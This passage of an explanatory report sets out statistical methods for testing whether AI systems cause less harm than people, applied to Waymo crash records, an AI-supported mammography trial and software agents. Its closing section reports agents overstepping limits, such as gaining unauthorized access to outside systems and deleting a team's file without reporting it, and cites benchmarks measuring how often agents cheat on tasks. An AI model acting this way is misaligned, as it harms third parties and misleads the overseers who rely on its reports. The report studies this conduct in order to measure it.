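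Chance variation in the national human record is tiny because the record includes tens of thousands of deaths a year. Matching the human record to the AI's conditions makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves fewer deaths to count, so chance variation matters more. Suppose human drivers in the matching places had 11 deaths in 1 billion miles. An AI with no deaths would need about 313 million miles to show that its rate was lower, compared with 272 million if the human rate were certain. If the human record were 2 deaths in 182 million miles, which is the same rate, the AI would need about 630 million miles, more than double the distance required with the larger record.

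A longer record doesn't fill in missing reports, so they need a different method. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (Elias and Tabri, 2024) tests dominance when part of the data is missing. The test calculates the highest and lowest curves that the missing data allow, and requires the first population's worst possible curve to dominate the second's best possible one. For harm, this means comparing the AI's highest possible exceedance curve with the lowest possible human one. The method works for either rule over a range fixed in advance.

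Kalra and Paddock give human drivers' crash rate as 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and an estimated 382 when unreported crashes are included. An AI driver whose crashes are all recorded would be safer than humans on either figure if it had 150 crashes over the same distance. If it had 250, it would have fewer crashes than the human estimate but would still fail a test that used only reported human crashes as the baseline.

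Bounds computed without assumptions about the missing data can be too wide to use. In Elias and Tabri's Australian data, about a third of the people surveyed didn't respond in the first year, and Elias and Tabri couldn't tell whether poverty had fallen when they allowed for the extreme possibilities. When they made moderate assumptions about how nonrespondents differed from respondents, they found evidence that it had. For crash data, the assumptions would be low and high estimates of under-reporting.

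### Checking the data as they arrive

All the tests so far assume that the evaluator fixes the amount of data in advance. In practice, a manufacturer would like to check the results every week and stop as soon as they look good. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers, and the company first tests whether it can drive 275 million miles without a death. If it fails, the company extends the test to the distance needed to pass with one death, then with two, then with three. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but the fleet has about an 11% chance of passing at least one of them.

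Arnold and colleagues developed anytime-valid tests, whose error rate holds however often anyone looks. The idea is to bet against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the AI is no riskier than people. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and pairs each AI task with a human one. For one harm level t, the evaluator stakes a share λ of the money on each pair:

- If only the AI's harm exceeds t, the evaluator wins the stake, and the money grows by a factor of 1 + λ.
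- If only the human harm exceeds t, the evaluator loses the stake, and the money shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ.
- If both exceed t or neither does, nothing changes.

When the claim is true, the bet is fair at best, so the money shouldn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a bettor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever having 20 times the starting money. An evaluator who raises the alarm at that point therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even after checking every task for years.

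If the AI alone exceeds the level with probability p and the person alone does so with probability q, the money grows fastest with a stake of λ = (p − q)/(p + q). For System C and severe harm, this is (15 − 10)/(15 + 10) = 0.2. Over 60,000 pairs, the AI would typically cause about 90 severe harms and people about 60, so the money would be 1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰, or about 20. These 60,000 pairs are close to the 62,000 tasks that the fixed test needed for an 80% chance of detecting C. The evaluator doesn't know p and q beforehand, so Arnold and colleagues estimate them from the earlier pairs.

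The evaluator doesn't know which harm level to bet on either, but can split the money across several levels, because an average of fair bets is also fair. If the evaluator always kept half of the money on a bet about "any harm", where C is much safer than people, that half would not grow, and the alarm would take about 80,000 pairs to go off. Arnold and colleagues therefore shift the money towards levels where the AI has looked worse so far. In one simulation, a version that kept betting on the wrong part of the range never made progress, while the versions that moved their bets did almost as well as if they had started in the right place.

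The researchers also compared their test with three older ones, including Barrett and Donald's. When the two distributions were identical and the researchers checked continuously, the false alarm rates of all three older tests soon passed 5% and kept rising, while the new test's rate stayed below 5%. When there was a real violation, the new test needed 116.7 pairs on average to detect it, compared with 126.0 for the best older test. Continuous checking therefore did not slow detection in that example, although the harm rates in most safety work are far lower than any in the simulation.

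The paper's real example tests whether batters do better against the baseball pitcher Blake Snell on their third turn in a game than on their first, with results ranked from an out to a home run. By the end of the 2020 season, the money had reached 17.4, just short of the alarm threshold. It passed 100 after about 500 pairs. The money from bets on home runs alone stood at about 32 in 2020, while bets on less extreme results had produced little evidence of a difference. In a safety record, the difference between the AI and people could likewise appear only at the most severe level.

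The method does not require the two harms within a pair to be independent, so an evaluator can match each AI trip with a human trip on the same road in the same weather. The error rate also holds if the AI changes with each software update, provided the claim is that the AI is no riskier than people at every stage.

For the second-order rule, the bets are on how far harm exceeds the threshold t, and harm must have a known maximum. A high maximum slows the test down. If the threshold is 1 and the AI alone causes a harm of 10, the bet wins the whole stake when the maximum is 10, but only 9/999 of it, or less than 1%, when the maximum is 1,000.

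### Why confirming dominance is harder

These bets can show that an AI is riskier than people, but the lack of an alarm doesn't show that it is safe. To show that, the evaluator has to bet against the claim that dominance fails, and dominance can fail in many ways.

Arnold and colleagues prove that no single bet works against every distribution that fails the first-order rule. Their counterexample can be restated in terms of harm. Suppose people cause no harm in 25% of tasks, minor harm in 50% and severe harm in 25%. One AI always causes minor harm, and it fails the rule because it causes some harm too often. Another causes no harm in 60% of tasks and severe harm in 40%, and it fails because it causes severe harm too often. A third AI behaves like the first in half of its tasks and like the second in the rest. It passes because it causes some harm in 70% of tasks, compared with 75% for people,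 and severe harm in 20%, compared with 25%.

A valid bet must not be profitable on average against either of the failing AIs. Its average result against the third AI is the average of those two results, so it can't be profitable there either. An evaluator using that bet would never gather evidence that the third AI is safe.

If harm has a limited number of levels, the evaluator can instead keep a separate account for each, betting that the AI is safer at that level. The AI passes when the smallest account reaches 20. This is another form of the minimum-t test. Arnold and colleagues prove that no other valid method gathers evidence noticeably faster in the long run. For System A, the account for any harm would reach 20 after about 1,700 pairs, and the account for severe harm after about 270,000.

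The method also needs a gap between the AI and people at every level it tests. If the two curves touch anywhere, the account for that level never grows reliably. On a continuous scale, the curves always meet at the extreme, so the evaluator must also restrict the range. Arnold and colleagues suggest drawing a confidence band around each curve that stays valid at all times, and declaring dominance once the AI's band lies on the safer side of the human band throughout the range.

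For deaths, the gap between the human and car rates can't exceed the human rate. Even if the car never killed anyone, the evaluator could at most double the money with each human death in the matched miles. Reaching 20 times the starting money would take five human deaths, or about 385 million miles at 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles.

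## A worked check of driverless cars against human drivers

Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the United States that publishes enough mileage for this kind of test. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo announced in September that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This figure compares the two exceedance curves at a single point, the bottom of the injury scale.

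### Crashes at each level of severity

Waymo's safety page gives crash rates at several levels of severity, with human rates for the same cities. The human figures come from police crash records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways, and are weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. The page doesn't list total counts, but they can be calculated from its other figures. For example, 841 fewer injury crashes and a reduction of 82.12% imply 183 crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. The 95% intervals below come from applying the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, to these counts.

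The figures for police-reportable crashes come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the American insurance industry's road safety institute, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The study covers about 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars from 2021 to 2024.

| Crashes at least this severe | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles | Do the data show Waymo is safer? |
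|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any damage | – | – | – | No usable human figure |
| Police-reportable | 64 | 1.28 (0.99–1.64) | 4.06 | Yes |
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.011 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | Yes |
| Death | At most 3 | At most 0.011 | About 0.022 | No |

The data therefore support restricted dominance from police-reportable crashes up to the threshold of serious injury. The smallest t statistic at these three levels is about 17, and the minimum-t test requires only 1.645.

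Waymo's cars were in about 80 crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, while human drivers would have been in about 437. These crashes can't be ranked between two grades of injury, because an airbag can go off without anyone being hurt.

Crashes below the police-reportable level cannot be compared reliably. As Waymo (2025) explained when it dropped the comparison, American rules now require companies to report damage below $1,000 only for some types of crash, such as those in which the automated car hit another vehicle. No record of human drivers' crashes uses the same rule.

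The injury benchmark corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The number of crashes avoided would fall much further, from 841 to about 513. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, which probably makes those comparisons slightly unfavourable to Waymo.

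Both crash rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. This is the right unit because a robotaxi that hits a human-driven car also adds a crash to its own record. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but 1.9 crashes. An evaluator who used the second figure as the baseline would make human drivers look 44% safer than they are.

The count of three serious crashes is the least certain. Waymo takes severity from police reports and classes a crash as unknown until it has one. The versions of the page with data to December 2025 and March 2026 also imply about three, so the latest 100 million miles added none. That could be luck, since fewer than two would be expected at Waymo's earlier rate, or some police reports could be missing. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces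 Waymo's federal report on a June 2026 collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in which a speeding SUV hit a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. Late reports could change the 95% reduction Waymo gives for serious crashes, but they are unlikely to change the conclusion. Human drivers would have had 58 such crashes, and Waymo's total could rise to 45 before the difference stopped being significant.

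### Deaths

Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. But its combined category of serious injury or death contains about three crashes, so at most about three were fatal.

Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This rate is higher than the national figure of 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles partly because it counts both drivers in a fatal crash between two cars. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's record is probably better than theirs for deaths too, but whether the difference is significant depends on the exact number of fatal crashes Waymo had. If the true rates were equal, Waymo would have had a 1.8% chance of no more than one fatal crash and a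 6.3% chance of no more than two, so the difference would be significant at the 5% level with one crash but not with two.

The result could depend on a crash that the robotaxi did nothing to cause. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This crash isn't in the data, which end earlier and don't cover Dallas. But Waymo's method counts contact with its car regardless of fault, so a similar crash in one of the five cities during the data period would probably count against Waymo.

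The federal reports also give only the worst injury in each crash, so the data can't show how many people were hurt. Waymo assumes one injured person per crash when it states that at least 841 people avoided injury.

### How IIHS counted minor crashes

Companies report many contacts that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports, which left 977 incidents across all companies. They then excluded about a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or the incident was not really a crash. They read the descriptions of the other 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

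Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Los Angeles has much more weight in the human average than in Waymo's driving, but reweighting the human average to match Waymo's mix of cities only changes the reduction to 67%.

The judgement about which crashes were reportable matters more. Of the crashes the researchers considered not reportable, 16% had some sign of police involvement. If that share also applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they excluded, about 49 should perhaps have counted. Adding all 49 would raise Waymo's rate to about 2.3 per million miles, which is still 44% below the human rate. This is a harsh test, since police may attend a minor collision partly because one of the cars has no driver.

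### Results by city

The next table splits the IIHS results by city and adds the change in injury crashes from Waymo's larger data set. The expected numbers are the human rates multiplied by Waymo's miles, and the intervals don't include any uncertainty in those rates.

| City | Waymo's police-reportable crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference (95% interval) | Difference in injury crashes, Waymo's data |
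|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | −76% (−84% to −66%) | −71% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | −71% (−89% to −37%) | −65% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | −35% (−58% to −4%) | −90% |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | +3% (−87% to +274%) | −84% |

San Francisco has the smallest significant reduction in the IIHS data, but the largest of the four in Waymo's. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure, and the human crash records support this. In San Francisco, 53% of the human crashes in the IIHS data involved an injury or death, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower reporting threshold explains some of the gap, but it would also arise if many minor crashes were missing from the San Francisco record. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS data show a reduction of about 76% in San Francisco. Only 14 more Waymo crashes would eliminate the smaller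 reduction for all crashes.

Waymo's 90% depends heavily on its baseline. For human drivers in San Francisco, Waymo uses an injury rate of 6.71 per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.28. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo used the denser city streets where its cars mostly drive and corrected for unreported injuries. Waymo's baseline is closer to the driving that its cars replace, but it requires more modelling.

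A stricter check takes the less favourable figure from each source, comparing Waymo's more complete count of its own injury crashes with the lower IIHS rates for human drivers. Waymo's injury rate is still 48% lower in San Francisco, 51% lower in Los Angeles, 59% lower in Phoenix and 64% lower in Austin. Waymo therefore has fewer injury crashes whichever baseline is right, although the size of the reduction depends on the baseline.

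The exception in Austin comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles. If Waymo's true rate there had been 68% below the human one, as it was overall, it would have had about a one in eight chance of two or more crashes. Neither crash injured anyone. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 38 times as far in Austin and had 11 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 68 over the same distance.

The Austin result doesn't undermine a claim about the four cities combined, because the pooled rate includes it. But the IIHS data can't show that Waymo is safer in every city, which the Families for Safe Streets proposal would require. If Austin were a real exception, the pooled result would also depend on where Waymo expanded next, because its overall advantage could disappear if the fleet grew mainly in Austin.

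Waymo has no record in cities it hasn't entered, and only a limited one in each city where it operates. In Jang's pricing study of robotaxi insurance, the statistical model gave each city's own record only 12% to 46% of the weight in estimating its crash rate, and gave most of the remaining weight to data from the other cities.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is greatest at intersections. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while its cars had 15. The gap is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 169 expected from human drivers and 88 for Waymo. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers.

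Teoh and colleagues found 15 reportable rear-end crashes between a Waymo and one other vehicle, and the Waymo was the striking car in only two. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% lower than the human rate. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so this difference could be due to chance. Waymo's record so far doesn't resemble that of Koopman and Widen's hypothetical fleet, which other drivers rear-end twice as often as human-driven cars.

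*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. The comparison doesn't require mileage data, so it can include every company that files federal reports. A language model sorted the written crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For crashes with no other vehicle involved, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Automated cars hit another car from behind about once for every eight times another car hit them from behind. Among human drivers, the two are equally common by definition.

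These shares cannot show dominance, because a company could have a better mix of crashes and still have more of every type. They do show where to look for exceptions that might not appear in a total. In the IIHS data, one exception is cyclists, with whom Waymo had three reportable crashes. That rate is 19% above the human rate, though the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.7 times the human rate. Federal reports also include very slight contacts with cyclists that people would rarely report.

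That result doesn't appear in longer records. According to Waymo's summary, a 2025 study by its own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. The table compares the study's reductions in injury crashes with those in the latest data.

| Injury crashes involving | 56.7 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | −92% | −93% |
| Cyclists | −82% | −86% |
| Motorcyclists | −82% | −82% |
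| Vehicles at intersections | −96% | −96% |

The reductions held as the fleet drove almost five times as far, but the evidence still has gaps. Waymo's cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, and human drivers would have had 13, a difference that is not statistically significant. An evaluator who required separate proof for each type of crash could not yet pass Waymo on head-on crashes.

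### Empty cars

When a robotaxi drives empty, a collision can injure fewer people. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimated the effect of empty cars for driverless cars in general. Among vehicles in sufficiently serious crashes, about 66% of the human-driven ones were in crashes that injured someone, compared with 28% of the driverless ones and 44% of the driverless ones with passengers. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in severity.

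Empty cars don't account for the whole reduction in injuries. Waymo notes that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and its airbag crashes fell by 82%, the same as its injury crashes. Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. Fewer injuries per mile benefit the public, unless the empty trips add traffic. A passenger who wants to know the risk of a ride needs a figure for occupied cars, and neither Waymo nor IIHS has the mileage to calculate it.

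### Insurance claims

Claims are the closest available evidence on at-fault crashes, because a third party normally claims against Waymo only if Waymo may be liable. Most crashes in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi should therefore not appear in the claims data.

The reinsurance company Swiss Re studied 25.3 million driverless miles with Waymo. NBC Bay Area reports nine claims for property damage and two for injury, where human drivers would probably have had 78 and 26. If the human figures are treated as exact, the 95% intervals are 78% to 95% fewer damage claims and 72% to 99% fewer injury claims. The study strengthens the case for driverless cars on minor harm, where police records are weakest. It provides little evidence about severe harm, because there were only two injury claims and a count of claims doesn't distinguish a sprained wrist from a fatal injury.

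### Objections to the comparison

Waymo supplies the mileage, writes the crash reports and helped produce the claims study. IIHS classified the crashes independently but relied on Waymo's mileage. Waymo replies that federal rules require the reports, that regulators can investigate omissions and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Modest errors also wouldn't change the result, because on Waymo's own baseline, the company would have to overstate its mileage by a factor of 5.6 for its true injury rate to equal the human one. In a statement that Waymo published in June 2026, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan says the consistent results across cities support the conclusions.

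The descriptions are a weaker point, because companies write them and their wording can influence the coding. The recorded point of contact showed that the automated car did the hitting in 26 crashes, but Jang's language model coded only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result. IIHS relied on the descriptions, although it counted any crash with an airbag deployment as reportable.

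Critics also say the average driver is a poor standard, and a Streetsblog USA headline calls the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo says nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, but a rough check is possible. Koopman estimates that unimpaired drivers have about 38% of the average death rate. If that ratio held for crashes of every severity, they would have 1.45 injury crashes and 0.08 serious ones per million miles. The upper ends of Waymo's intervals, 0.78 and 0.032, are well below both. Waymo would narrowly fail on police-reportable crashes, where the unimpaired rate would be 1.56 and Waymo's interval extends to 1.64. But impairment probably contributes less to minor crashes than to fatal ones, so the true unimpaired rate for police-reportable crashes is likely higher and easier for Waymo to beat.

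The comparison also matches conditions only partly. Waymo's baseline adjusts for place but not for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the figures cover motorways, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, describes the cars as safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

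These records leave out some harms, and Hawkins, a transport journalist, reports that safety advocates call the data incomplete. The December 2025 gridlock in San Francisco, for instance, isn't counted unless something hit one of the cars. Waymo answers that a crash does count if a robotaxi stops unexpectedly and another vehicle runs into it. That doesn't cover a patient whose ambulance arrives late, or a collision between two other cars that swerve around the robotaxi without touching it. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that weren't part of the collision, so the comparison treats both kinds of driver alike, but it omits a harm that could be more common with robotaxis.

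### Other operators

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's competitors publish few or no mileage figures, so we can't do even the first step of this test for any other company.

They counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's crash rate would be below the study's human average only if its cars had driven more than 10 million driverless miles. The researchers judged Cruise's car to be a likely or possible main cause in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. With so few crashes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

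Zoox, another robotaxi company, had 10 reportable crashes, including those with a person supervising. When Jang left out Waymo, the other companies' cars struck another vehicle from behind about a seventh as often as they were struck from behind, but the interval for that ratio runs from zero to almost half. This suggests that they also rarely run into the car in front, but it doesn't measure how often they crash. A regulator who required proof of dominance would have to refuse all these other companies for now, including any that are as safe as Waymo. Teoh and colleagues recommend mandatory mileage reports by month, place and type of operation, which would let the safe companies show that they are safe.

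## Applying the rule to clinical AI and software agents

Comparisons of robotaxis with human drivers rely on police records collected for other purposes. In medicine, the comparison can be better because a randomized trial measures the human baseline at the same time and in the same conditions as the AI. For software agents, which write code, run commands and manage files for their users, most of the data needed for a comparison are missing.

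### A trial with its own human baseline

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish breast cancer screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

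Randomization largely matches the conditions, because the two groups differ only by chance in age, risk and other characteristics. The baseline is also realistic, since the women would otherwise have had double reading. But the trial compares radiologists with radiologists who use AI, so it can't show that AI could do the job alone.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant.

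The benefit looks larger when measured by detection rates than by interval cancers. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found may be ones that would have appeared after two years or never caused symptoms. Interval cancers are therefore the better measure of harm.

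The trial also recorded how serious the interval cancers were, which gives three points on each exceedance curve. The table uses the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The totals in the first row, the t statistics and the lower two ratios are calculated from the published figures.

| Interval cancers at least this serious | AI group (53,043 women) | Control group (52,872 women) | Ratio of rates (95% interval) | t statistic |
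|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) | 0.9 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62–1.14) | 1.1 |
| Stage T2 or higher (mostly over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52–1.21) | 1.1 |

The AI group did better at every level, but the smallest t-statistic is 0.9, below the 1.645 that the minimum-t test requires. If AI does reduce interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 460,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of showing it.

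The rule would be even harder to satisfy if the scale included false alarms as the mildest harm. About 15 women per 1,000 had a false alarm in each group, far more than had an interval cancer, so the two curves would almost touch at the bottom of the scale.

### What a non-inferiority margin allows

Gommers and colleagues used an easier standard, a non-inferiority margin of 20%. Their null hypothesis was that the AI group's true rate of interval cancers is at least 20% higher than the control group's. They would reject it if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so the AI passed narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper end to about 1.21.

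Unlike strict dominance, a margin allows some extra harm. The trial's margin was 20%, which at the control group's rate is 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. The trial also applied its margin only to the total number of interval cancers, so the AI could have passed with fewer cancers overall but more large ones, which dominance would rule out.

The argument for a margin is that a strict test will almost never approve a system that is exactly as good as people. With a margin, such a system will pass if the trial is large enough. It would need about 270,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of passing. In a trial the size of the Swedish one, its chance would have been about one in four.

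Tolerating extra harm makes sense only if the new method has some other benefit. Here it reduced the radiologists' workload, which could give them time for other patients. But the extra harm can accumulate if each new system is compared only with the one before it. After three generations, each 20% worse than the last, the rate of missed cancers would be 73% higher than at the start. Regulators can prevent this by always comparing new systems with the original human baseline.

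A regulator could also combine the two ideas by applying the margin at every level of severity:

P(X > t) ≤ 1.2 × P(Y > t) for every t.

This has the same form as the safety bound for quantilizers, with a much smaller factor. In the table, the AI would pass for all interval cancers and for invasive ones. It would narrowly fail for stage T2 or higher, where the upper limit is 1.21, even though its observed advantage was largest there. Rare harms produce wide uncertainty intervals, so a regulator who wanted the AI to pass would have to allow a wider margin for the most serious cancers, where most patients would want a narrower one.

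### A unit of exposure for software agents

Risk can be measured per mile driven or per woman screened, but software agents have no agreed unit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters. It describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

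Anthropic found three of the cases in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It found the fourth among transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched a more varied set of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as severe, so the rate became one in 120 million. Nearly all of the change came from the larger denominator. Only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed possible signs of internet access, and an agent without access can't break into anyone's systems. Among those 9.2 million, the rate is one in 2.3 million.

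At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran the test with internet access deliberately enabled and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. An employer can't tell from either rate, about one in five or one in 120 million, how often an agent will do this at work. The denominator for that estimate should include only tasks in which the harm was possible and the agent had the safeguards that customers get.

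Even a "run" is hard to define. Osogami points out that an agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, or pass them to another agent. He prefers to count actions, because an agent can observe its own actions and developers know in advance which ones it can take. Counting actions works for limiting an agent's autonomy, but it is a poor way to compare agents with people. If an agent takes 5,000 small steps to do a job that a person does in 50, and both do equal damage, the agent will look a hundred times safer per action.

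A completed task is probably the best unit, because it is what the employer would otherwise pay a person to do. Tasks range from renaming a file to rebuilding a database, so an evaluator would have to compare people and agents on the same mix of tasks, or weight each task by how long it would take a skilled person.

### A cheating rate without a human figure

Employees also take shortcuts and delete the wrong files, but nobody keeps a national record of this as police do for crashes. Tests of agents mostly compare one model with another. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

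*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest at 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

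A company can use these scores to choose between models or check whether a new version is an improvement, but not to tell whether a cheating rate of 0.8% is better or worse than an employee's. A rough idea of human behaviour is enough to reject the worst models. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 63% of runs, and no employer would expect people to cheat that often in the same runs. Judging the best models requires measuring the human rate, because the result depends on whether people would cheat in 0.5% of runs or 5%.

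The average also depends on which scenarios the test includes. An agent that cheats every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, the same as an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. If users rarely encounter that one scenario, the first agent would cheat much less in practice than the second. Another test with its own set of tempting shortcuts, the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 models.

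Measured cheating rates also depend on the instructions and on how cheating is counted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares three audits of AI performance on cybersecurity tasks, which found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, 3.4% of successful attempts and, in Kouremetis's own audit, 37.1% of passes. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 tasks each under three sets of instructions. The strictest set prohibited specific tricks and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under it.

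People in a baseline study would therefore need the same instructions, tools, time limit and definition of cheating as the agents. Some of the models in Kouremetis's study searched the internet for published solutions, which programmers do every day at work.

The same monitor should check the records of both the people and the agents. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to find cheating and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. If supervisors checked the people more thoroughly than the monitor checked the agents, the agents would look safer than they are.

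### Measuring people and agents on the same work

A direct comparison could start with Gray Swan's kind of test. If skilled employees would cheat in 2% of runs and the agent's true rate were 0.8%, showing that the agent does better would take about 1,200 independent runs by the employees and another 1,200 by the agent. If each run took a person an hour, the employees would work about 1,200 hours, which an AI company or a regulator could afford.

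The people would have to behave as they do at work, though. Osogami notes that people act differently in job interviews. A volunteer who knows that researchers are counting shortcuts will probably take fewer of them, which would make the human baseline too strict, but one with no job to lose may take more.

A company could avoid this by copying the mammography trial. It would randomly assign similar requests to employees or agents, and reviewers who didn't know who had done the work would grade any damage. If employees caused significant damage in one task in 1,000 and agents did so half as often, confirming the difference would take about 37,000 tasks each from employees and agents. A large company could collect that many support requests or small code changes. For damage a hundred times rarer, it would need 3.7 million each.

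### Grading the damage

Reviewers would need a severity scale that applies to people as well as agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the Reward Hacking in the Wild project, has one they could start from. The project collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and used a language model to grade them by how hard the damage was to undo.

| Grade | Meaning | Reports | Share at this grade or worse |
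|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No real damage | 1,468 | 99.3% |
| Minor | Recoverable loss | 1,373 | 58.6% |
| Significant | Real cost to recover | 618 | 20.5% |
| Severe | Irreversible or critical harm | 121 | 3.4% |

Another 27 reports had no grade. The last column describes reports rather than tasks, so it can't be read as an exceedance curve for the agents' tasks. Nobody knows how many tasks the users' agents completed without trouble, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a badly named variable. The project also warns that it hasn't verified the reports.

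The first-order rule needs only a ranking of harms, and recoverability is a sensible basis for one because it applies equally to an employee's mistake and an agent's. But the grade depends partly on the victim's precautions. Deleting a file is a minor harm if there was a backup and a severe one otherwise. If a company gave agents only well-backed-up systems and left the fragile ones to its staff, the agents would look safer for that reason alone. Random assignment would correct this too.

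### Work that no person does

Some agents work faster or do more work than any employee would. If each of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts contained ten minutes of human work, one person working full-time would need more than 40,000 years to produce them.

The right comparison depends on what would happen without the agent. If a company would hire people to check a thousand contracts, their error rate is the baseline, even if they would take months and the agent takes an hour. If the company would use an older program, that program's record is more relevant than a person's. If nobody would do the work, the baseline is zero harm from doing it, and a strict rule would reject every agent that ever made a mistake. It is then more reasonable to weigh the work's benefits against its risks and set an absolute limit on harm.

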